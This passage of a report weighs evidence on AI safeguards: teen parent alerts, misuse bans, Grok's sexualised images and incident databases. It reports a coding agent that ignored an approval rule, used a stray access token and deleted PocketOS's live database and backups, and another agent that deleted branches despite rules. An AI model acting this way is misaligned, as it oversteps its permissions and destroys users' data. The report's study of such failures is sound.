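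Alerts did arrive on an account that the testers had used for weeks. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from it, and the parent received one alert about suicide or self-harm and another about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. All the prompts came from the same imaginary child, whose parent needed to hear about each problem promptly rather than receive hundreds of messages. Two alerts are therefore not the failure rate of over 99% that Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) suggests. It is fairer to criticise the alerts because neither gave the time of the conversation and no more came as the crisis continued.

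Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. The Center's test is evidence against this. The Center left its four newly linked accounts alone for at least a day, and the British and Irish parents then received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm.

The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although their accounts sent the same questions and the researchers kept checking for at least five days. The three-hour wait can't explain that. The software may have missed the signs, or a reviewer may have decided that a list of test questions didn't look like a child in danger. OpenAI would have to release its records to settle this.

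The Center said ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is accurate if each of the 120 conversations counts as a case, but counted by family, the alerts failed for two of the four families.

### How the company's figures and the critics' can both be right

The published results differ in what they count and in what they call a failure.

| Result | What was in the sample | What counted as a failure |
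|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 65% fewer failures | Real conversations about suicide and self-harm | Any departure from OpenAI's guidelines |
| OpenAI: 9% | Over 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm | Any departure from OpenAI's guidelines, according to an automated grader |
| Common Sense Media: 26% | 201 prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource | No hotline, professional or medical resource |
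| Center for Countering Digital Harm: 41% | First answers to 30 difficult questions on four accounts | An answer the group's researchers judged harmful |
| Steel and colleagues: 38% for ChatGPT's app | Attacks over several turns, covering six kinds of harm | Harmful content in full |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT has 100,000 conversations about self-harm in a week. In 2,000 of them the user asks questions as difficult as the Center's, and 41% of those conversations produce a harmful answer. In the other 98,000 the rate is 0.2%. That makes 820 harmful answers among the difficult conversations and 196 among the rest, or about 1% overall. OpenAI could then truthfully report that 99% of conversations were safe, even though 41% of the Center's tests produced harmful answers.

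In this example, about four-fifths of the harmful answers come from 2% of the conversations. If the people in those conversations are also the most determined to hurt themselves, the average rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger. Tests with difficult questions are then useful, even though they exaggerate how often a typical teenager gets a bad answer. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use.

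Each organisation also has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI wants parents to trust its product. The Center campaigns for tighter control of technology companies and reported that its earlier research was helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which runs the group's AI tests, takes money from philanthropy and industry. Publishing the full prompts and answers would let outsiders check the judgements, though some answers are too dangerous to publish.

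### What simulated teenagers can't show

These figures don't measure whether fewer young people get hurt. OpenAI sees what people type but usually not what they do next, and tests that use invented teenagers can't measure harm to real ones. A fall in conversations about suicide could mean that fewer users are suicidal, or that suicidal users are confiding in ChatGPT less. OpenAI could learn more from a randomised rollout of new protections, if it also had a way to follow what happened to users.

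Simulated users work best for checking whether a safeguard operates. Researchers can use them to test whether an alert reaches a parent's inbox, without putting a real child at risk. They are less useful for predicting how a teenager will react. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes prompts that imitate the questions young people ask, but a tester keeps going for as long as the plan requires, while a real teenager might give up after one refusal or return to the subject every night for months.

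In the test, ChatGPT for Teens named hotlines less often and trusted adults more often than the earlier version did. Naming a hotline helps only if the teenager contacts it, and some would be more willing to talk to an aunt or a teacher. The test couldn't measure what teenagers do with the advice, so it can't show whether the change helps or hurts.

There is a little evidence that some users follow a chatbot's advice to contact a helpline. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reports that an Irish messaging helpline is hearing from more young people referred by chatbots. These young people tend to be more distressed than others, and staff need longer to calm them down.

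That could be good news, if chatbots are prompting people in serious trouble to seek help they would otherwise have gone without. It could also mean that people talk to a chatbot instead of a person until their condition has worsened. The helpline doesn't know how many other people saw its details in a chat and never got in touch, so it can't calculate a success rate for referrals.

### When protection does harm

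If a chatbot refers people to crisis resources too readily, they may have stopped reading the referrals by the time they need one. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's responses included one.

Blocking a conversation is a blunter measure. Meta AI's filter did very well in the McGill audit because it cuts off a dangerous exchange before the model can reply. The same filter might leave someone who has just said they want to die with only an error message. Steel and colleagues deliberately measured only harmful answers, arguing that companies already lose out to competitors if their chatbots refuse too much. That seems much less true for people in crisis, who are a tiny share of users and may be in no state to look for a better chatbot.

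OpenAI paused the Irish test account partway through the Center's questions and warned the parent that it would do so. The pause prevented further harmful answers to the tester. A real 13-year-old might have lost the only place they felt able to talk about the problem, although the warning would at least have let a parent know to check on them.

Alerts have a similar trade-off, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million teenagers show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,350 teenagers correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings are false. OpenAI recognises this problem in its own measurements and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

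Human reviewers can remove many of the false alerts before a parent sees them, but this takes time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. If the reviewers who decide on alerts are similarly overloaded, OpenAI has to accept late alerts, more false alerts, or a detector that sends reviewers fewer cases.

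A correct alert can also be dangerous. In one message from Common Sense Media's test, the writer said their father would "kill me right now" if ChatGPT contacted him. The group counted the lack of an alert as a failure for all four teenagers in the test, including Amara, whose father is abusive. Alerting an abusive parent could cause the harm the alert is meant to prevent. A safer system would let a teenager choose another adult to be alerted, or connect them directly to a counsellor.

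Teenagers who know about the alerts may also hide what they are going through, or register as adults to avoid them. That would be a form of displacement, and the tests with 19-year-old accounts suggest that it wouldn't be difficult. Parents who have linked an account and heard nothing may worry less, but the American and Canadian parents in the Center's test could not have relied on the lack of an alert as a sign that their child was safe.

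## Account bans and Grok's image restrictions

OpenAI closes the account when it finds someone using ChatGPT to run a scam. Unlike the alert it may send a parent when a teenager seems to be in danger, the ban is meant to protect people other than the user. Whether it does depends on what the banned person does next.

### From a written rule to a ban

X, Elon Musk's social network, prohibits sexualised images of people who haven't consented to them, but a written rule stops only people who choose to obey it. In January 2026, X users got thousands of sexualised images an hour from Grok, a chatbot built into the site. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the research group CIR, points out that people who asked for such images were probably breaking X's terms.

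Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company enforces its rules. Investigators find suspicious accounts through detection tools, staff, outside partners and public information. They review the user's activity, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve safeguards. Where appropriate, Anthropic also shares its findings with authorities and other companies. A provider can instead start with a warning or a suspension, as the hypothetical developer does in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

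Unlike a misuse filter, a ban usually comes after the model has helped the user, so it can prevent only the harm that the user has not yet done.

### What the companies disclose

The companies' threat reports are mostly collections of case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including scams, fake job offers and covert political campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports the damage that some of them caused.

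In one case, Anthropic banned a group that it links to Russian espionage. The group had targeted more than 20 organisations and stolen a database of over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

These figures describe harm that happened before the bans. Anthropic also tries to estimate how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, based on the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The benefit of a ban is the further damage the attackers would have done if they had kept their accounts, which can't be calculated from a list of past thefts.

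The cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they aren't typical misuse. Its largest published set is broader. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. But it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. People who went further into an attack probably left more detail, so the sample may overstate how advanced the average attacker was.

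Anthropic found almost no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, whose safeguards, it says, greatly reduce their ability to help with harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may be why it found so little, but attackers may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or the company may have missed some misuse.

### Do banned users stop?

Some users continue after a ban. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described the return of a covert influence operation that probably came from Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), described people who appeared to use OpenAI's models together with those of another American AI company. Someone who uses several companies' models can lose one account and continue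 with the others.

Attackers can also use accounts that belong to other people. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters suspects stole AI access keys from companies they broke into, and that one suspect used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the attacker's own account would not have stopped this. Closing the account the key belonged to would have, but it would also have cut off a customer who had done nothing wrong.

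Others can keep using an attacker's methods after a company bans the attacker. In November 2025 Anthropic exposed a hacking campaign, probably by a state-sponsored group, in which AI agents did much of the work. By September 2026 it was finding the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the set-up.

This evidence may understate how effective bans are, because a company can recognise a group that comes back but can't tell whether one that disappears from its logs has quit or switched to an open-weight model. Even when a group returns, the ban may have delayed it and cost it money.

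The number of bans doesn't show whether banning accounts reduces misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts misuse a model in one year, and the provider bans 1,000 of them that year and 2,000 the next. The provider may have become twice as good at finding the same amount of misuse, which leaves 8,000 accounts active instead of 9,000. Misuse may have doubled while detection stayed the same, which leaves 18,000. Or the provider may have banned the same 1,000 people twice each.

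To tell these apart, the provider needs an estimate of misuse that doesn't depend on its usual detection tools. It could have investigators check a random sample of accounts each month, and it could publish how many banned users it later recognised on new accounts.

### The surge on X

Outsiders can measure misuse of Grok on X more easily because much of it happens in public, where users mention Grok's account in a post and the chatbot replies. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let people use Grok to edit images on X without the original poster's permission or knowledge (dated timeline in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Live Coverage*). Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and girls.

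The trend grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. The *New York Times* article estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

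Using a broader definition that included men and children, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok on 5 and 6 January. Five leading deepfake websites averaged 79 an hour over the same period.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center estimated this figure by scaling up from 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, so chance alone allows a true total from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center also counted pictures of children in revealing swimwear, not all of which would necessarily meet a legal definition of abuse material.

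Still, these counts come much closer to measuring harm than most evidence on safeguards does. A wrong dose in a drafted message injures a patient only if they take it, but making a sexualised image of a real person without consent wrongs that person immediately. Posting the image publicly does further damage, whatever viewers do next. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, who described isolation and a lasting break in their social lives.

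The number of images doesn't measure how much people suffered, because one picture may reach a million viewers and another almost nobody. Researchers also can't always tell whether a picture shows a real person, or whether that person agreed to it.

### Before and after the restrictions

X restricted Grok twice. On 9 January (8 January according to the *Times*), it limited image-making on X to paying users, but the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a restriction that Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported also covered paying users.

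AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, produced the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Its first report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covered 20,000 images that Grok had posted around the New Year and found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of them. The follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), put the share below 10% by 13–14 January.

Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected a much larger sample of about two million public conversations with Grok. They examined 50,041 in which it had produced an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request. A human reviewer checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers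 the share to 2.94%.

| Dates | Source | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Bouchaud | 53% of images | People in minimal attire |
| 29 December–8 January | The Center, in Conger and colleagues | 65% of images | Sexual poses, revealing clothing or fluids meant to look sexual |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | At least 41% of images | Sexualised images of women |
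| 5–6 January | Oh, in Fortune | 85% of images | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images |
| **9 January** | | | **X limits image-making to paying users** |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Under 10% of images | People in minimal attire |
| **14 January** | | | **X announces a block on revealing edits of real people** |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | About 3% of conversations with an image | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled |

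Only the two AI Forensics results use the same measure before and after a restriction. Fontana and colleagues draw no conclusion about change over time, because they have no data from before January's restrictions and their definition is narrower than the others. They also couldn't retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations. If all of those images were abusive and users or moderators had deleted them for that reason, the true share would be nearly 6%.

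Even so, their data make it very likely that the number of public images fell steeply. The 1,526 confirmed cases are about one in 1,300 of the conversations they collected. At that rate, matching January's peak of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day would have taken more than 260 million public Grok conversations a day. If the narrower definition missed nine in ten comparable images, it would still have taken more than 26 million.

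A few users made many of the remaining images. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, nine accounted for 20% of the cases, and the 170 who made more than one image accounted for 56%. Banning those nine accounts early could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, provided their owners didn't open new ones. CIR argues that the paywall should make such bans more effective, because banned users will find it harder to return under a new name if the service requires billing details.

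### How much of the fall did X cause?

X's restrictions probably caused most of the fall in January. Demand was still high just before the first restriction: CIR's keyword search found 1,625 abusive requests in a single hour on 7 January. AI Forensics measured the much lower share of revealing images only about a week later. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fading interest among users can't explain why Grok stopped fulfilling those requests.

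AI Forensics found the lower share of sexualised images on the day of the announcement and the day before it, which doesn't fit the explanation that the 14 January block caused most of the drop. X may have switched on its new filters before announcing them. The paywall may also have changed who was requesting images, if people who had joined in as a joke wouldn't pay to continue. But a paywall alone would probably reduce the number of images more than the share that were sexualised, so unannounced filters seem likely to have contributed.

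Waning curiosity probably matters more for the low numbers in February and March. The surge had started as a craze, and Musk helped to spread it. Indicator counted at least 30 posts from 7 and 8 January alone in which he celebrated Grok's growth and features. Once he and the press turned to other subjects, fewer people may have thought of asking. Daily figures for requests and the share that Grok fulfilled would separate the two causes and allow an interrupted time series analysis, which compares the trend before and after a change. X has the data, but in late 2025 it refused Fontana and colleagues' request for research access.

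Governments threatened X throughout the surge. India demanded action on 2 January and gave the company 72 hours to report back. French prosecutors, Malaysia's regulator, the European Commission and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had all stepped in by 5 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by the middle of the month. Those two blocks would have removed some users. Otherwise, government pressure is mostly a reason why X restricted Grok rather than a rival explanation for the fall. Without that pressure, X might not have acted as quickly, since Musk had responded to the first complaints with a laughing emoji.

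Formal enforcement was much slower than the threats. Ofcom opened its investigation in January. It did not reach the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law until October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Restricting new images also did little for people whose pictures were already online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, people could still open the picture through its direct link.

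### Where the images went

Users could easily get around the restrictions by using Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics found that these produced far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the group analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is consistent with the fall on X, but without a matching sample from before the restrictions, we can't tell how many people had moved from X to the app and website.

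Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters. They gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and in many cases told it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%), a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts every time. A user whom Grok blocked on X would therefore have got little help from those three chatbots, but could have kept using Grok itself.

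The problem lasted well beyond January. In June 2026, WIRED found explicit fake images of famous women on Grok's image service, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The company removed the images that WIRED had identified.

People can also move to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied an earlier episode. In spring 2025 the US Congress passed a law against posting intimate images without consent, and within a week MrDeepfakes, a major site for deepfake pornography, shut down. The researchers used activity around other kinds of pornography on three other sites to predict how deepfake activity there would have developed without these events, then compared the prediction with what happened.

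Activity rose above the prediction on all three. A deepfake board on one site gained an average of 737 extra posts a week, and 4chan's board for adult requests gained about 3,300. In a sample of 1,000 threads on the 4chan board, 86% began with a request for a sexualised fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

That study is good evidence that the law and the shutdown did not reduce activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes. Image generators were improving quickly, so deepfake boards might have grown faster than other pornography anyway. The rise on the first site began before the law passed. 4chan had also been offline for much of the second half of April, which makes its trend harder to predict.

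The extra posts are also few compared with Grok's output. The growth that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured totals roughly 4,000 posts a week, while Grok at its peak made more sexualised images than that every hour. Many people who asked Grok to undress a stranger probably did so because it was free and took one sentence, and would not have joined a deepfake forum to do it.

Moving to Grok's app takes less effort, so more of them may have done that, but nobody has published a count of the images they made there. On X, Grok automatically posted each image publicly, often in a reply under the victim's own photo. A user of the app has to save the image and post it separately, and some won't. The restrictions could therefore have reduced public humiliation considerably, even if many people kept making images in private. However, images made in the app could be more explicit.

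## The AI Incident Database and mandatory reports

Grok's images on X were unusually easy to count because they were public. Most harm involving AI happens in private conversations or inside companies, and outsiders learn of it only if somebody tells a journalist, a court or a regulator. Incident databases collect these accounts, and some new laws require companies to report incidents.

### How the databases collect cases

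The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies mainly on members of the public, who submit news articles and other reports, and on its editors, who also search for cases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the database includes near misses as well as cases where an AI system appears to have contributed to actual harm. Several reports of one event share one entry. A later event with the same causes, harms and system can become a "variant" of the first instead of a new incident, so a safeguard that fails many times in the same way may add only one incident to the total.

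The OECD's monitor uses software to identify AI incidents in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day supplies groups of articles about AI. Language models sort these into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could cause harm; and unrelated news. To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to a new one, and a model checks whether any of them belong together. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

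The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity (Kumar, HN and colleagues, *The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). It collects no cases of its own, so it can't independently confirm AIID's account of AI incidents.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). By late 2026 its incident numbers had reached at least 1783 (AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers*), though the highest number may not equal the total. *AI Incident Roundup*, a summary by one of the database's editors, lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). Later editions list 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, February 2026) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026), which leaves 109 for February to April.

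The jump to 148 is poor evidence that harm increased. At least 15 of those entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local news. Other entries describe events from as early as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a total about ten times larger. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from roughly 17,600 in mid-September. The hazards include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Incidents and hazards have become a smaller share of all AI news, so the total has grown partly because journalists are writing more about AI.

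### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which handles bookings for car-rental businesses. The hosting company Railway stored the data. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1469*, contains a short summary, the companies involved, a date, three news reports and the MIT labels. It has no field for safeguards, so a researcher has to look for information about them in the news reports.

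One of these, the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), gives enough detail to reconstruct what happened. The agent was working on a test version of the software when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume also held the live data and the backups.

| Safeguard | What happened | How it failed |
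|---|---|---|
| Instruction to get approval before destructive commands | The agent didn't follow it | Ignored |
| Cursor's protections against destructive actions | They didn't stop the command | Bypassed, or never applied to this command |
| Limits on the token, created only for managing web domains | Railway's tokens gave access to everything | Absent |
| Confirmation before deletion | Railway's interface didn't ask for it | Absent |
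| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | Worked as designed, but the design was poor |

Accounts of the damage differ. The article reports that PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and faced weeks of rebuilding its records. AIID's summary adds that Railway helped recover data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but no recovery, probably because the OECD's software writes each summary when it first adds the event.

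The explanation of the failure is also poorly supported in places. Much of it comes from a social media post by PocketOS's founder, who had got the agent to explain itself, and a model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate. The MIT labels list the AI as the cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the risk. Those labels are reasonable, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had made the same mistake.

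### What incident records are good for

The PocketOS case suggests requiring confirmation through a channel the agent can't use, a fix that researchers could test. A collection of cases can also show which kinds of failure people have overlooked.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public complaints about coding agents. In one, a developer using Google's Gemini CLI wrote rules against deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice because the software had loaded the rules without enforcing them. Only 3 of the 30 episodes involved a broken control like this. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Showing users the limits of their existing controls may therefore help, although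 Yan chose well-documented cases and the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Records can also expose gaps in benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, including 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. The researchers compared their collection with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all contain an attacker's instructions, so a safeguard could get a perfect score on it without being tested on a failure like the one at PocketOS.

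### Counting missing and failed safeguards

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models from different companies to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm for whether anyone had stopped the system. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical for physical systems and agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, because a system stopped in time may never cause an incident.

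*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) sorted 62 agent failures by the first layer of control that could have interrupted them. In 52 cases (84%), that layer was a control on the individual agent, such as a limit on its access. The sorting rule makes this result likely, because it assigns a failure to the agent's own controls whenever they could have caught it, even if human oversight also failed.

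Language models did the initial coding. When one model coded the incidents twice from differently worded instructions, agreement beyond chance was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between that model and one from another company was 0.64. Settling their disagreements added 13 incidents that the first model had left out, about a fifth of the final sample.

People also find this kind of coding difficult. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and many kinds of AI. Two people coded the incidents, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 in a sample of 150, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure type provisional. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) mainly to how people deployed, governed or used a system, and 196 (15%) to the model or its technology.

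Jiao and colleagues gave each incident only one main failure code, which can hide a missing safeguard. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. They coded this as a reliability failure, although they note that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Anyone counting missing review gates from the main codes would leave this case out.

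For 390 of their 487 records (80%), Kumar and colleagues found no information in their sources on whether a control had worked, so they left control outcomes out of their statistics. They also report no independent agreement between reviewers, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. Yan coded alone, so there was no agreement to measure. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

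### Why incidents can't show an effect

Even perfect records of what went wrong would leave out how often things went right. Suppose that a confirmation step cuts the chance of an agent destroying data from 5 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 1,000, and that most people use it:

| Invented example | Sessions | Incidents | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a confirmation step | 100,000 | 100 | 400 |
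| Without one | 10,000 | 50 | 0 |

The step prevents four out of five incidents among the people who use it. But a database that captured every incident would show that the step was in place in two-thirds of them, and a reader might conclude that it doesn't work. To measure the step's effect, researchers need the number of sessions in each row, which incident databases don't have. The 400 prevented incidents leave no record, because news outlets don't report deletions that didn't happen.

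News coverage also distorts the counts. If journalists become more interested in a popular agent's failures, its incident count will rise even if its safeguards have improved, much as Charlotin's count of invented citations can rise while a court rule works. The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor's data more safely, to track the share of coverage each of 14 themes receives.

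Missing details are a further problem because researchers can't classify an incident correctly without knowing which safeguards were switched on. In the PocketOS incident, it is unclear from the article whether the agent bypassed Cursor's protections or whether they never applied to the command.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could reduce dependence on journalists. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers of the largest models. The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

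| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
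| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest incidents and infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
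| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The American laws set a very high threshold for reporting. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The PocketOS deletion wouldn't qualify, and in most circumstances one teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot wouldn't either. The European definition includes single deaths and serious damage to property, so it could include far more cases, but only for the systems and models that the Act covers. Before it can report a harm, the company also has to learn of it and connect it with its product.

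None of these laws requires companies to include usage figures with their incident reports, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate incident rates. California will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so outsiders probably won't be able to tell which safeguards were in place. The European reports are the most likely to be usable for calculating rates, if regulators also collect usage figures and national authorities count incidents in the same way.

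Countries still designing their schemes could ask for those figures from the start. After an OpenAI agent broke into a health department website, Australia announced a regulator with the power to require rapid incident reports, according to an entry in the OECD monitor.

### How drug safety adds a denominator

Drug regulators have long worked with voluntary reports that miss most cases. They treat a cluster of reports as a warning, compare the number of reports with the number of people who took the drug, and then look for better data.

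In 1999 American health officials had 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies who had received RotaShield, a new vaccine against a stomach virus. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the illness's normal rate officials expected 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination. The 15 reports were still notable because doctors report only some of the cases they see and most of these babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

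Officials suspended the vaccine while researchers compared babies who had the obstruction with similar babies who didn't. They found a strong link between the vaccine and the obstruction, and estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 babies vaccinated. The reports and the number of doses had shown that the question was urgent, but researchers needed the comparison to determine whether the vaccine raised the risk.

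The same first steps would work for AI agents if companies published usage figures:

reports per session = incidents per session × share of incidents reported

If two agents each have 20 reported deletions, one from 10 million sessions and the other from 2 million, the second has five times as many reports per session. It may be five times as dangerous, or people may be five times as likely to report its failures. Researchers therefore also need an estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

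### Estimating unreported incidents

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database found 60 of the second's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it found 40% of all incidents too, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general:

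estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both

The two lists contain 290 different incidents between them, so if the total is about 500, as estimated, about 210 are missing from both. The estimate is very sensitive to matching errors. If researchers fail to recognise 10 of the 60 shared incidents as matches, it rises from 500 to 600.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AIID and the OECD's monitor clearly break this assumption, because both depend heavily on the news. Suppose 300 of 1,000 incidents are newsworthy, and two databases each find half of those and 2% of the rest, independently within each group. Each database lists 164 incidents, about 75 of them shared, and the formula estimates a total of about 360 instead of 1,000. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their own sources,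 which overlap and aren't random samples, so the number of duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

A second list of incidents would be more useful if it came from a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or a survey of companies that use agents. Researchers could check how many of those incidents also appear in AIID to estimate the share that AIID misses. They would still have to divide the corrected total by the number of uses to get a rate, and compare similar users with and without a safeguard to learn what it prevents.

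## Study designs that could measure the effect

Researchers can use five study designs to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents. This section lists them from strongest to weakest, starting with the one that needs the fewest assumptions.

### Randomising users or clinicians

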